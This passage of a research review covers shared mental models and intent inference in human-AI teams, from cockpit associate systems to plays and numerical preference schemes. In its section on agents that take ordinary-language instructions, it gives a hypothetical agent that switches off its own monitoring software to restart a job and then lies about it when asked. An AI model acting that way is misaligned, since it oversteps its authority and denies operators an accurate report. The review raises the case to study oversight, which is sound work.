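**Comparing concept maps.** Comparing concept networks, as in the flight-combat experiment, can also work for an agent that stores concepts and the links between them, as the 2017 framework does. Most machine-learning systems don't store concepts this way. Researchers could ask a language model to rate the same pairs of concepts, but the ratings would mean little unless they predicted what the agent did.

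According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, most authors think mental models are best measured by the expectations they produce. This suits mixed teams because the person and the AI agent don't have to store knowledge in the same form. For example, a researcher can ask a pilot what the autopilot will do next, then compare the answer with what the autopilot does.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a harder test. People would build a house with an agent in Minecraft while random faults affected what the agent perceived, decided or did, and they would have to work out why it had deviated from what they expected. Asking for the reason matters because someone can be right by luck, as three of the Army company commanders were. Even after a good result, the person's predictions may stop working if the agent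 learns or is updated, with no sign of this until one fails.

The review describes a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards that used a questionnaire to ask people how well they and a virtual agent understood each other. Higher ratings went with more trust in the agent. More trust went with more commitment to the task, which went with better performance. The ratings capture only the person's view, and a fluent agent may make people think they share an understanding with it when they don't.

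In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) use probability to infer a misunderstanding from behaviour before it does harm. In one of their examples, a surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine, a drug that restores clotting after heart surgery. The trainee should give it over 5 to 10 minutes. A trainee who misunderstands the request and gives it all at once can cause a life-threatening reaction.

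The program starts with a probability for each mental model that the trainee might have. It then multiplies that probability by how likely each observed action would be under that model:

probability of a model, given the actions ∝ initial probability × likelihood of action 1 × likelihood of action 2 × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models are equally likely at first. A trainee with the correct model stays silent in 50 per cent of the steps before the request, and a trainee with the wrong model stays silent in 80 per cent. After three silent steps, the odds of the wrong model are (0.8 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 4 to 1. The program makes the same kind of calculation for the surgeon, picks the most probable model for each person and reports a mismatch if the two models differ.

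Seo and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated operations. The trainee had the wrong model in 155 of them, and the program detected 119 of these (77 per cent) at the moment of the surgeon's request. Its overall accuracy was 66 per cent, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the trainee's model was correct. The researchers consider false alarms less important when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a single dangerous moment, but false warnings at this rate throughout a flight would add to a pilot's work, and the pilot might start ignoring them.

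The test involved no real people, and the program already had the exact probabilities that generated the simulated behaviour. Nobody has such numbers for a real anaesthetist. They may be easier to get for an AI agent, because its developers can run it thousands of times and count what it does. The method still considers only the misunderstandings that somebody has listed in advance. It also can't distinguish between two models that lead to the same actions. For example, an autopilot that prioritises saving fuel and one that prioritises punctuality might fly identically until a storm makes those goals conflict, which is when the pilot most needs to know the autopilot's priority.

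### What recent reviews conclude

The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes a study that compared all-human teams with teams containing one or two agents. The mixed teams needed clear communication about goals. The researchers had no way to evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could conclude about how mixed teams think.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments and other empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. It concludes that human-agent teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI, adjust how much they delegate as the task changes, and see enough of what the AI is doing to rely on it appropriately without extra burden. This agrees with the Georgia Tech results. The review did not formally grade the quality of the studies because their methods varied too much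 for a single scale, so its conclusion is a better guide to what the literature suggests than to how far to trust it. The studies most often examined performance and trust, and shared mental models were not among the five most common subjects.

Kargarnovin and colleagues also ask for studies that follow teams over time and in real workplaces. Longer studies are needed because the experiments on shared models were short. No participant spent more than 17 minutes on the spacecraft task, and the whole cooking study took about 20 minutes. Human crews build their shared models over weeks of training and work, and an operator's model of an agent may improve or go out of date over a similar period.

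## What does it cost when an agent guesses a person's intent wrongly?

An agent that estimates a person's intent will sometimes get it wrong and do the wrong thing. The person then has to notice the mistake, work out what happened, correct it and decide how far to trust the agent next time. Designers of military cockpits have dealt with these problems since the 1980s, and their experience is a large part of the case for letting people see and change an agent's estimate of their intent.

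### How an agent estimates intent

One way to estimate intent is to match a person's recent actions to a plan. Designers write a library of goals, the plans that could achieve each goal, and the actions in each plan, and the software looks for the plan that fits best. For example, if a helicopter pilot turns sharply and swings the weapons round, those actions fit a plan for responding to an enemy better than a plan for flying to the next waypoint.

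Some actions reveal nothing about intent, and Schneider treats identifying the actions that do reveal it as a separate step. People learn to do this very early. In research Schneider cites, infants followed an adult's head movements to see what the adult was looking at, but infants who understood blindfolds were less likely to do so if the adult was wearing one. Similarly, a cockpit program needs to ignore a switch that the pilot knocked by accident.

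Another method calculates a probability for each goal, using the rule that Seo and colleagues applied to the trainee anaesthetist. It divides each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a helicopter crew comes across an enemy vehicle, and the software estimates whether the pilot intends to attack it or slip past. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the mission plan implies a 30 per cent chance of an attack and a 70 per cent chance of slipping past. The pilot then drops behind a ridge, which pilots do 80 per cent of the time before an attack and 40 per cent of the time when slipping past. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for an attack and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for slipping past, so the probability of an attack rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or 46 per cent. The pilot then brings up the weapons page, which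 pilots do 60 per cent of the time before an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Multiplying again gives 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 and 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028, so the probability of an attack rises to 0.144 ÷ 0.172, or 84 per cent.

Software that rearranges the displays when the probability that the pilot intends to attack reaches 80 per cent would now do so. It would be wrong in about one such case in six even if all the probabilities were accurate, and they often won't be. The calculation treats the two actions as independent once the goal is known, but a pilot who is safely behind a ridge may look at the weapons page only because there is time.

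The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the mission plan had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, the same two actions would have raised it to only 39 per cent. A crew that has just received a new order by radio may therefore be well into an attack before the software recognises it. Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, describe this weakness in assistants that depend on a plan fixed in advance. When the situation changes, the plan becomes outdated and the assistant can no longer help. They propose software that recalculates which actions would lead to each goal and allows for uncertainty about the mission and its surroundings. As of 2023, they had not yet tested this design with pilots.

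A correct guess can also cause trouble, because the person's intention may be a mistake. Schneider distinguishes systems that assume the operator's intent suits the situation from systems that check that it does before acting on it.

### Associate systems

The largest attempts to use intent estimation in a cockpit were American military programmes to build associate systems. An associate was meant to behave like a capable human colleague, covering roughly the whole job and taking the initiative when necessary, but generally following the pilot's lead. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries, costing at least $240 million. They also classify Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, as the most widely deployed associate, although its developers had little contact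 with the military programmes.

The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate was meant for single-seat fighters, whose pilots had more information than they could absorb. It began in the mid-1980s with parallel contracts of about $40 million each for Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, and by 1991 both companies had demonstrated it on a full simulated mission. The software inferred the pilot's intent mainly by deduction from the mission plan and what the aircraft could do. Harry Funk and Christopher Miller, who had worked with these systems, later judged that the Pilot's Associate had been too autonomous.

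The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. It ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how it worked. Before take-off, the crew's mission became a network of tasks, each with conditions for starting and finishing. During the flight, the software compared this network with the pilots' actions and outside events. If the pilots seemed to be pursuing a different plan, it revised the list of active tasks, then rearranged the displays to match.

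On the way to a target, for example, the map would show a wide area with the planned route. When an unexpected enemy appeared, the software would zoom in, hide the route symbols and show where the enemy could see and shoot. If the crew then decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page. These changes save the pilots a lot of button-pressing if the software has identified the task correctly, but remove information the pilots were using if it hasn't.

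The designers therefore gave each pilot a small display of the software's current estimate. Its four illuminated buttons showed, in words, the overall mission context and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software. A pilot who saw a wrong entry could press its button and replace it with a different task. Earlier associates gave pilots no such direct way to see and change the estimate.

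### The simulator tests

In early 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the system in a full mission simulator. Each pilot had about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours of classroom training beforehand. Each crew flew 14 shorter scenarios and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours. They flew half of these with the associate and half without it, using the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment.

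The associate reduced the pilots' average workload rating from 57 to 46 points on a standard questionnaire, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and of effort from 63 to 49. The pilots' ratings of their own performance did not change significantly. Miller and Hannen published these results before the objective performance data had been analyzed.

Pilots said they had to override or correct the display changes between "seldom" and "now and then". They thought the software frequently recognised when they were responding to an enemy. They also reported that, between "seldom" and "now and then", it switched to that task when they intended to continue past the threat. These are pilots' impressions on five-point scales, so they don't give an error rate. Despite the mistakes they reported, all eight pilots left every display feature on throughout the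 full missions, although they could have turned any of them off.

The workload reduction is good evidence for the associate as a whole, but weak evidence for intent estimation alone. Because time and money were limited, the software estimated the crew's intent for only one task, responding to contact with an enemy. The associate also included planners and software that combined sensor data, and the crews flew the comparison missions without any of these components.

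### Did the display make pilots more tolerant?

Pilots rated the usefulness of the four-button display at 4.25 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant "of considerable use", though some complained that they had not had enough training with it. Miller and Hannen suggest that the display and the software's predictable behaviour may have helped pilots tolerate the software's occasional mistakes. The display could plausibly have helped because a pilot who sees "attack" on the button immediately understands why the map has changed, and can fix the cause with a press instead of rearranging several screens.

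The tests can't confirm this because every crew that had the associate also had the display. Predictability might be enough to explain the pilots' tolerance. They rated the software as almost always predictable, and its designers had built in a numerical penalty for putting information where a pilot would not expect it. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied predictability and accuracy separately in a desktop program with a changing toolbar. Increasing either one made users much more satisfied, and increasing accuracy also improved their performance and made them use the toolbar more. So people may accept an adaptive interface that is usually right and behaves consistently, even if they can't see its estimate of their intent.

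The errors in the simulator were also fairly mild. A wrong estimate could bring up the wrong page or hide a useful symbol, and the pilot could change it back. The designers had planned for the software to reassign tasks between the pilots and the automation, but they left this out of the tests. Pilots might have been much less forgiving if a wrong estimate had sent a radio report or taken over a sensor.

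An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some crews the associate without the buttons and others a version that shows the estimate but doesn't let them change it. If seeing the estimate is what matters, crews with the view-only version should do nearly as well as crews with the full one.

### The case for stating intent

Funk and Miller (2001) argue in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* that even perfect inference might not be good enough. They say an agent that adapts without announcing it resembles a "strong but silent" crew member, a type known to cause problems in human cockpits. In their everyday example, you mention to someone that you need milk, and your car's navigation system tells you to turn right. Even if the instruction is correct, you don't know whether the turn leads to the shop or to your original destination unless the system also indicates that it has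 added a stop.

In their view, designers have to trade off how well the software adapts to the situation, how much work the person has to do and how predictable the software is. The person can manage the adaptation, which adds workload, or the software can manage it, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. They think software in a complex setting probably can't both reduce workload and stay perfectly predictable. Their solution is to let people tell the system what they intend, correct it and see it accept the correction.

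This argument comes from experience of building such systems, and Funk and Miller did not test it against an associate that worked silently and made no mistakes. People trust some silent automation, such as an automatic gearbox, which has a narrow job and whose mistakes the driver feels at once. A pilot, however, may not discover for minutes that a route planner is planning for the wrong goal.

Miller goes further in a 2017 chapter, which Schneider summarises as arguing that inferring intent and acting on it automatically is prone to errors and miscommunication. Miller prefers that operators state their intent using a small set of named plans, called plays. Schneider replies that a brief command still leaves a lot unspecified. To carry out "watch that building" well, an agent needs to know the situation and something of how the operator wants it done, so stating the task reduces the need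 for inference without removing it.

Lucy Suchman makes a related argument about machines in general in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argues that successful interaction does not depend on recognising intent reliably. People constantly misunderstand each other slightly, but they manage because they can notice and correct the misunderstandings. By this standard, designers should worry less about how often an agent misreads a person and more about how easily the two can correct the mistake.

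### Five costs in one incident

The autopilot incident from the start of this report shows what happens when a misunderstanding is hard to repair. Schneider takes it from Lee, Hwang and Leiden's *Intent Inference-Based Flight-Deck Human-Automation Mode-Confusion Detection* (2015). Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, quote a pilot's account of what is probably the same incident. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when air traffic control cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing.

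The cause was a hidden rule in the autopilot's "capture" mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off as it nears its target altitude. If the pilot enters a new, lower target during the capture, the autopilot's response depends on the altitude at which the capture began. In Degani and Heymann's example, an aircraft climbing to 9,000 feet begins the capture at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, the pilot enters a lower target. If the new target is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to it. If it is 6,000 feet, which is below where the capture began, the autopilot abandons the capture and the aircraft climbs indefinitely.

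This autopilot did not estimate intent with probabilities or a library of plans. Its designers had fixed in advance how it would interpret the command, and their interpretation was wrong for this pilot. The costs were the same as those of a wrong estimate:

- **The wrong action.** The aircraft climbed when it should have descended, and ended up 4,500 feet above its cleared altitude.
- **Time to notice.** The climb was gentle, about 300 feet per minute, and no warning sounded. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, the aircraft had been climbing for nearly seven minutes since the clearance.
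- **Diagnosis.** The pilots had little chance of working out the cause. The rule was not in the manual or the training, and the cockpit did not display the altitude at which the capture began.
- **Correction.** This was the easy part. The pilot began an immediate descent.
- **Lost trust.** Degani and Heymann write that after such events, some pilots blame themselves, while others report a malfunction and ask a mechanic to fix it. The mechanic finds nothing wrong because the autopilot is working as designed.

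Almost all the lost time passed before anyone noticed the problem. A faster way to command a descent would have saved a few seconds, while a clear message such as "climbing, no target altitude" might have saved minutes. Degani and Heymann argue that training would not have been enough either, because a pilot who knew the rule would still have lacked the number needed to apply it.

Lee and colleagues propose using intent estimation to catch this kind of error. Software can infer from the pilot's inputs that the pilot wants to descend, compare this with what the aircraft is doing and flag the mismatch. Because the estimate is used only to alert someone, a wrong one causes a false alarm instead of a wrong manoeuvre.

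A team of several agents also loses time while some of them follow an old plan after others have changed to a new one. Schneider suggests having one agent estimate the operator's intent for all the others. A wrong estimate would then mislead the autopilot, the route planner and the sensor software together, but the operator would have only one entry to correct.

### Guess, ask or show?

A simple calculation can compare three ways for an agent to handle uncertain intent. It can act silently on its best guess, ask the person first, or act on the guess while showing it. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right and *E* the cost of an error that nobody catches in time. Asking costs *A*. Looking at the displayed guess costs *V*, the person catches a wrong guess with probability *d*, and correcting it then costs *R*. The average costs are:

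- guessing silently: (1 − *p*)*E*
- asking first: *A*
- showing the guess: *V* + (1 − *p*)[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*E*]

These numbers are invented. Suppose the agent is right 90 per cent of the time and an uncaught error wastes 60 seconds. Asking takes 5 seconds, looking 1 second and correcting 4 seconds, and the person catches 80 per cent of errors. Now suppose a heavy workload triples the time for asking, looking and correcting, and halves the chance of catching an error. In the last row of the table, an uncaught error also wastes 600 seconds instead of 60.

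| Average cost per decision | Guess silently | Ask first | Show the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 6 s | 5 s | 2.52 s |
| Heavy workload | 6 s | 15 s | 7.08 s |
| Heavy workload, serious error | 60 s | 15 s | 39.48 s |

With a normal workload, showing the guess is clearly best. With a heavy one, it is slightly worse than guessing silently, because the person spends longer looking and still misses most of the errors. Showing the guess beats guessing silently only if the looking time, *V*, is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*E* − *R*). This limit is 4.48 seconds with a normal workload and 1.92 seconds with a heavy one, where looking takes 3 seconds.

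A better design could change this result. If the busy person catches only 40 per cent of errors, but looking still takes 1 second and correcting still takes 4, showing the guess takes up 4.76 seconds on average, which is again less than guessing silently. The guess therefore has to stay quick to check and correct when the person is busy. Slower correction adds little to the average directly, but a busy person may not bother with a correction that takes several steps, and the error then remains as if nobody had noticed it.

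The calculation also partly supports the opposing view that a good enough agent doesn't need to show its estimate. With a normal workload and the original numbers, guessing silently takes the least time once the agent is right more than about 98 per cent of the time. But this assumes that an uncaught error wastes only a moderate amount of time. When it wastes 600 seconds, asking is best even with a heavy workload, because people miss too many of the errors on the display.

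The formula leaves out lost trust and assumes that people answer questions correctly. It also assumes that *p* stays the same under a heavy workload, when the agent's guesses are likely to be worse.

Miller and Dorneich warn designers against relying too heavily on inferred intent, and recommend designing the interface to allow for wrong inferences. An off switch is a crude answer because it also removes the useful help. They suggest that the system could ask permission before changing a display, announce a change before or after making it, or let the user return quickly to the previous view. Asking permission makes sense if an error would be serious, while a quick way back is enough if the user will notice the error at once.

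### Agents that take instructions in ordinary language

An agent that accepts ordinary language can take instructions that no designer planned for, but it has to fill in whatever the speaker left out. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) gives the example of asking someone to fetch an object "without waking the baby". A person understands that this means moving carefully and quietly, and most people who saw a sleeping baby would do so without being told. A robot needs these expectations made explicit. Because the unstated part of the request is about how to do the task, an agent could fetch the right object and still fail by waking the baby.

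An agent can also mistake what an instruction permits. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get a stalled job running again, and the agent takes this as permission to switch off the software that monitors it. When the operator asks, the agent denies it.

A clearer statement of limits might have helped if the agent misread the instruction, but it would not have been enough if the agent recognised the limits and went ahead anyway. The false denial matters in both cases, because showing an estimate of intent helps only if it matches what the agent is doing. An operator who has only the agent's own account may have almost no chance of catching the error, however clear the display is.

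### When inference is the only option

Sometimes an agent can't ask people what they intend. Some systems in Schneider's survey of intent estimation predict the movements of other drivers, who have no connection to the car's software. Others try to identify the goals of people attacking a computer network, who will conceal or disguise what they are doing. An explicit record of intent doesn't help with people who can't or won't contribute to it.

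A teammate may also be too busy to answer. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had no sensor that could detect small-arms fire, so its designers had the software monitor the pilot for reactions such as evasive turns, swinging the weapons round and certain radio calls. A pilot under fire has no time to select a new task from a menu. Because the software has no other way to detect the attack, an occasional false alarm is acceptable.

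People also fail to state their preferences when they have time. Funk and Miller cite research in which users of adjustable systems tried only a small fraction of the available settings and often put up with a poor configuration. An agent that waits for explicit instructions may therefore run mostly on default settings that the user never chose. If the agent infers a likely preference and shows it, the user only has to recognise whether it is right, which is usually easier than specifying it.

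Some decisions still need an explicit answer from a person, however likely the estimate of intent is to be right. Miller and Dorneich point out that the laws of war require a person to authorise the use of force. Software that infers that a pilot intends to attack can bring up the weapons page, but the pilot must authorise any firing.

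## What forms can an explicit representation of intent take?

Designers have recorded intent for machines as graphs of goals, logical formulas, named plans, sets of numbers and ordinary sentences. To compare these forms, suppose a pilot wants a drone to watch a compound until dusk without being noticed from the ground, and to save fuel where possible. The purpose is to tell the commander when a particular truck leaves.

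### What makes a representation explicit

A representation of intent is explicit if the operator can inspect and edit it and several agents can share it. A program can hold a lot of information about intent without meeting these conditions. Associate systems, for example, could exchange messages with other software, but according to Schneider they sent only the actions they had selected. If an associate sent the autopilot a command to fly a wider circle, the autopilot would have no record that the purpose was to avoid being noticed, so it couldn't choose an altitude for the same purpose.

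Training a neural network spreads whatever corresponds to the pilot's intent across a very large number of weights. A specialist with the right tools may be able to find some of it, but a pilot can't look up the priority given to fuel or change it in flight.

Agents that infer intent separately can also disagree even if they all calculate correctly. Suppose the pilot slows the drone and zooms the camera in. The autopilot has data only on the speed, and the sensor software only on the zoom. Both start by assigning equal probability to two possible main goals for the pilot, saving fuel and getting a sharper picture.

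Pilots slow down 80 per cent of the time when saving fuel and 60 per cent of the time when they want a sharper picture, so the autopilot calculates a 57 per cent chance (0.8 ÷ 1.4) that the pilot is saving fuel. Pilots zoom in 20 per cent of the time when saving fuel and 70 per cent of the time when they want a sharper picture, so the sensor software calculates a 78 per cent chance (0.7 ÷ 0.9) that the pilot wants a sharper picture. The autopilot may then climb to save fuel when the camera needs to be lower.

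If the two actions are independent once the goal is known, an agent with both observations would get 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a sharper picture and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for fuel. Normalising these gives a 72 per cent probability that the goal is a sharper picture. One shared estimate would have prevented the conflict, although each agent would still have to work out what "sharper picture" means for its own job.

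### Graphs of goals and plans

A plan-goal graph alternates between goals and the plans that could achieve them. For the pilot's task, part of it might look like this:

- Goal: find out when the truck leaves
  - Plan: watch the compound from the air until dusk
    - Goal: reach the area
      - Plan: fly the direct route
      - Plan: fly behind the ridge
    - Goal: keep the compound in view
      - Plan: fly a close circle
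      - Plan: fly a wide circle

This form is useful for recording why the drone is doing something, because the reason for each plan is the goal above it. If cloud hides the compound from the wide circle, an agent can go up one level, find that the goal is to keep the compound in view, and try the close circle.

It also matters whether the operator gives the agent a goal or a plan. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, says that an agent with a goal should achieve it by any means available, while an agent with a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. Either agent should report if it can't comply. Suppose the truck could leave on a track that the agent can't see through the trees from its planned circle. An agent with only the plan will keep circling, while an agent with only the goal may fly low over the trees, where everyone can hear it. Miller therefore lets supervisors add actions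 or states to avoid or include, and a policy on which outcomes are more valuable.

Graphs are less suited to preferences that affect many tasks. "Save fuel where possible" affects the route, the circle and the speed, so the designer has to build it into each of those choices. If saving fuel and staying unnoticed can each have high or low priority, and every task needs a separate plan for each combination, five tasks need 20 plans. A third such preference raises the total to 40.

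Whether a graph is explicit depends on who has access to it. The four buttons in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate made a small part of its task network explicit by letting pilots see and change the current tasks. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a much more extensive display called Goal Terrain, which would show people and agents the same goals and subgoals, the progress on each and whether each still looks achievable. Agents could query it instead of interrupting someone. Goal Terrain is a concept, so the expected reduction in communication is only a prediction.

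### Joint intentions and shared plans

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out what it means for a team to intend something together. In their theory, a member that privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant can't just drop it, but remains committed to telling the others. For example, if the sensor software detects the truck five miles away, it has to tell the autopilot as well as stop filming the compound.

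SharedPlans, a related theory by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, describes the intentions and beliefs that members need in order to work together on a plan that is still incomplete. *Dynamic intention structures I* (Hunsberger and Ortiz, 2008) explains that each member holds, among other things, an intention of the form "I intend that we do this". A later version of the theory also bars members from making certain decisions on their own.

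Hunsberger and Ortiz address the problem of representing different people's intentions about the same thing before it has been chosen. Suppose Alice intends to rent a car, which she hasn't chosen yet, and Bob intends to drive it to California. In standard logic, Alice's intention is written as "Alice intends that there is some *x* such that *x* is a car and Alice rents *x*". The *x* has no meaning outside that formula, so Bob's intention can't refer to the same car.

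The drone's software has the same problem if the autopilot has not yet chosen a circle and the sensor software must film from whichever one it chooses. Hunsberger and Ortiz give each intention a record with named fields, and the undecided item gets a name that other records can use before it has a value. Simplified, the two records would be:

| Field | Autopilot's record | Sensor software's record |
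|---|---|---|
| Name | circle-1 | film-1 |
| Free to choose | *v*, a circle | nothing |
| Chosen by another | nothing | *v*, the circle that the autopilot selects in circle-1 |
| Action | fly *v* | film the compound from *v* |
| Conditions | the compound is in view from *v* | the truck is identifiable |

Software can translate each record into a logical formula. The autopilot's becomes:

IntTh(Autopilot, circle-1, (∃*x*)(Done(fly *x*) ∧ Circle(*x*) ∧ InView(Compound, *x*)))

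The autopilot intends that it fly some circle from which the compound is visible. The records also specify who decides what, which prevents the sensor software from picking a different circle. None of the other forms represents unfinished decisions this precisely.

The records are less suited to preferences that can be met to varying degrees, such as "save fuel where possible", than to conditions that are either true or false, such as "at least 40 per cent of the fuel remains". A pilot also can't be expected to write formulas in flight, so this form would need an interface that translates them to and from something simpler.

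### Plays

A play is a named plan that an operator calls and adjusts, as a coach does in American football. For this task, the pilot might call the play "Watch", with the compound as the target, dusk as the end time and a minimum distance of four kilometres. The pilot could leave the route and the choice of aircraft to the software.

Miller describes a prototype planner for missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. It offered three top-level plays. An operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator and the planner shared a model of the task, so the operator didn't have to specify that the mission consists of flying in, attacking and flying out. The planner could produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections. Operators who wanted more control could specify further details, such as whether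 the aircraft flew in formation. If the target was too far for the available fuel, the planner reported that it couldn't make a plan.

Plays can also specify how much authority the agent has. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, lists seven levels, from full authority with no duty to report down to no authority. At the levels in between, an agent might act unless the operator overrides it, wait for approval, or only comment on the operator's own plan. The level can differ between parts of a play, so the pilot could let the software choose the route freely but require approval before it moves the drone closer to the compound. The level of authority is an important part of how someone wants a task done, though earlier versions of the play-calling software had mostly kept it fixed.

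### Do plays improve performance?

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that this sort of flexible delegation can improve performance, situation awareness and acceptance, and balance workload better. In the three experiments in Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues' *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots, using plays, manual control by waypoints, or both. The researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved system performance.

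*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) summarises a simulation that compared three levels of automation for attacking a target. With individual tools, the operator needed six steps: arm the laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to an armed drone, switch to that drone, arm the missile and fire. Short scripts reduced this to four steps, and a single play reduced it to two, selecting "Prosecute Target" and firing. Operators with plays reacted faster on the main task, were more accurate on a secondary task and reported lower workload.

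In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of people share a pool of simulated drones. Each pair had to deal with high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages, in that order of priority. They used manual control, tools for managing the cameras, or plays. Plays gave the best overall accuracy and the highest combined score, which weighted each task by its priority. But the sample was 12 men aged 19 to 25 who all played video games for at least ten hours a week and had never flown a drone. Trained crews might gain less from plays because they are already quick at the manual steps.

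These experiments suggest that plays are useful tools, but they are weaker evidence for the value of explicit intent. A play lets the operator state a task briefly, but it also automates several steps, so operators may have done better because they had less to do by hand. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every group the same automation and vary only whether operators call it by name or the software starts it when it infers that they want it.

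### When no play fits

Plays should help most in the situations their designers had in mind. Fern and colleagues expected the benefit to depend on how well the available plays suited each task. If two trucks leave the compound in opposite directions, and the pilot has only one play for watching a place and another for following a single vehicle, neither play covers both trucks. The pilot can still build a response from smaller commands. In Miller's 2005 example, an operator can command a whole flight over a target, only the journey to it, or each waypoint separately.

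This fallback keeps the pilot in control but is slow, so a busy pilot may be tempted to call the closest available play and assume the software will work well enough. A pilot who normally relies on plays may also be out of practice at manual control. Adding a new play on the spot would help next time, but the mission-planning prototype didn't let operators define new top-level plays. Miller also warns that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

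### Numerical trade-offs

Numbers can express preferences that apply across many tasks. *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2020) represents intent as one number between 0 and 1 for each objective. An operator who considers stealth very important, speed slightly important and safety somewhat important might have the intent (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). The pilot's preferences about watching the compound might be 0.9 for staying unnoticed and 0.3 for saving fuel.

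Software then scores each possible path on each of the same objectives, giving 1 to the best available path and 0 to the worst. Shaikh and Goodrich treat the intent as a set of minimum scores and gradually lower them until a path qualifies. Paths that require the operator to give up less rank higher.

In the experiment, each minimum fell in steps of 15 per cent of its original value. Suppose a wide circle scores 0.8 for staying unnoticed and 0.28 for fuel, while a close circle scores 0.5 and 0.9. Neither meets both of the pilot's original minimums, 0.9 for staying unnoticed and 0.3 for fuel. After one step the minimums are 0.765 and 0.255, and the wide circle qualifies. The close circle qualifies only after three steps, when the minimum for staying unnoticed reaches 0.495.

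An earlier method treated the intent and a path's scores as vectors and measured the angle between them. This can go wrong when the environment changes. Suppose an operator weights speed at 0.9 and stealth at 0.1, and the robot's path has exactly those scores. If the enemies then move away, the path's stealth score might rise to 0.7 while its speed score stays the same. The angle would grow from 0 to about 32 degrees, so the robot might look for a new path even though the current one has improved. If the intent were expressed as minimum scores instead, the robot would keep the path.

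Shaikh and Goodrich asked 50 people online to rank four paths on each of nine maps by how well they matched a written instruction such as "go quickly", and analysed the answers of 47. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the software's averaged 0.71. It rose to 0.91 when people's ranks for each path were averaged first. On every map, the median participant gave first place to the path the software ranked first, but people's rankings of the other three paths matched the software's less closely.

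This is good evidence that the software can match paths to preferences once it has the numbers. It doesn't show that operators can supply them, because the researchers converted the written instructions into numbers themselves. They also picked paths that ranged from the best match to the worst, which makes agreement easier. None of the instructions combined more than two objectives. The maps were static, and the older method produced the same ranking on eight of the nine, so the advantage in a changing world remains untested.

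The numbers are also hard to interpret. A value of 0.3 for fuel reflects both how much the pilot cares about fuel and what score is good enough. Because the software scores each path against the others available, the same 0.3 may correspond to a different amount of fuel on every map. Schneider's ranked list avoids these problems by recording only which goal matters more.

Miller describes another use of numbers, for commanders who have to share limited communications capacity. A commander writes rules in advance, such as giving any request for weather information an importance of 0.2 but raising it to 0.8 if the request comes from a particular reconnaissance task. The software applies the most specific rule that matches. It can also combine the rules of several commanders, for example by averaging one commander's 0.5 and a superior's 0.7 to get 0.6. These rules can cover requests that nobody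 predicted individually, as long as they fall into a defined category.

### Free text

The pilot could also write: "Watch the compound until dusk without being noticed. Save fuel where you can. The commander needs to know when the truck leaves." These sentences explain what to do, how to do it and why. Writing them takes no special training, and language models can now turn such instructions into actions. Programmers already keep similar instructions in files that coding agents read before starting work.

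The weakness of such statements is that the reader has to fill in a lot, as with the request to fetch something without waking the baby. For example, "the truck" is clear only to a reader who knows which truck is meant. Holder points out that what a robot needs to know beyond the order depends on its job. A robot that has to stay hidden must understand what cover the terrain offers, while one that detects objects must know which objects matter and where they are likely to be. People also bring different assumptions to these statements. Holder cites a 2002 analysis that found American and Australian soldiers prioritized different components of intent.

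### How the forms compare

The entries on speed in this table are judgements based on how each form works, except for the five selections in Miller's prototype.

| Form | Part of intent it captures best | Who can read it | How long a change takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and plan graph | Why and what | Software built for it, and operators if a display puts it into words | Seconds to select an existing task, much longer to design and test a new one | Preferences that affect many tasks |
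| Formal shared plan | What, and who decides each detail | Software and specialists | Almost no time for software, too long for a busy operator without an interface | Degrees of preference |
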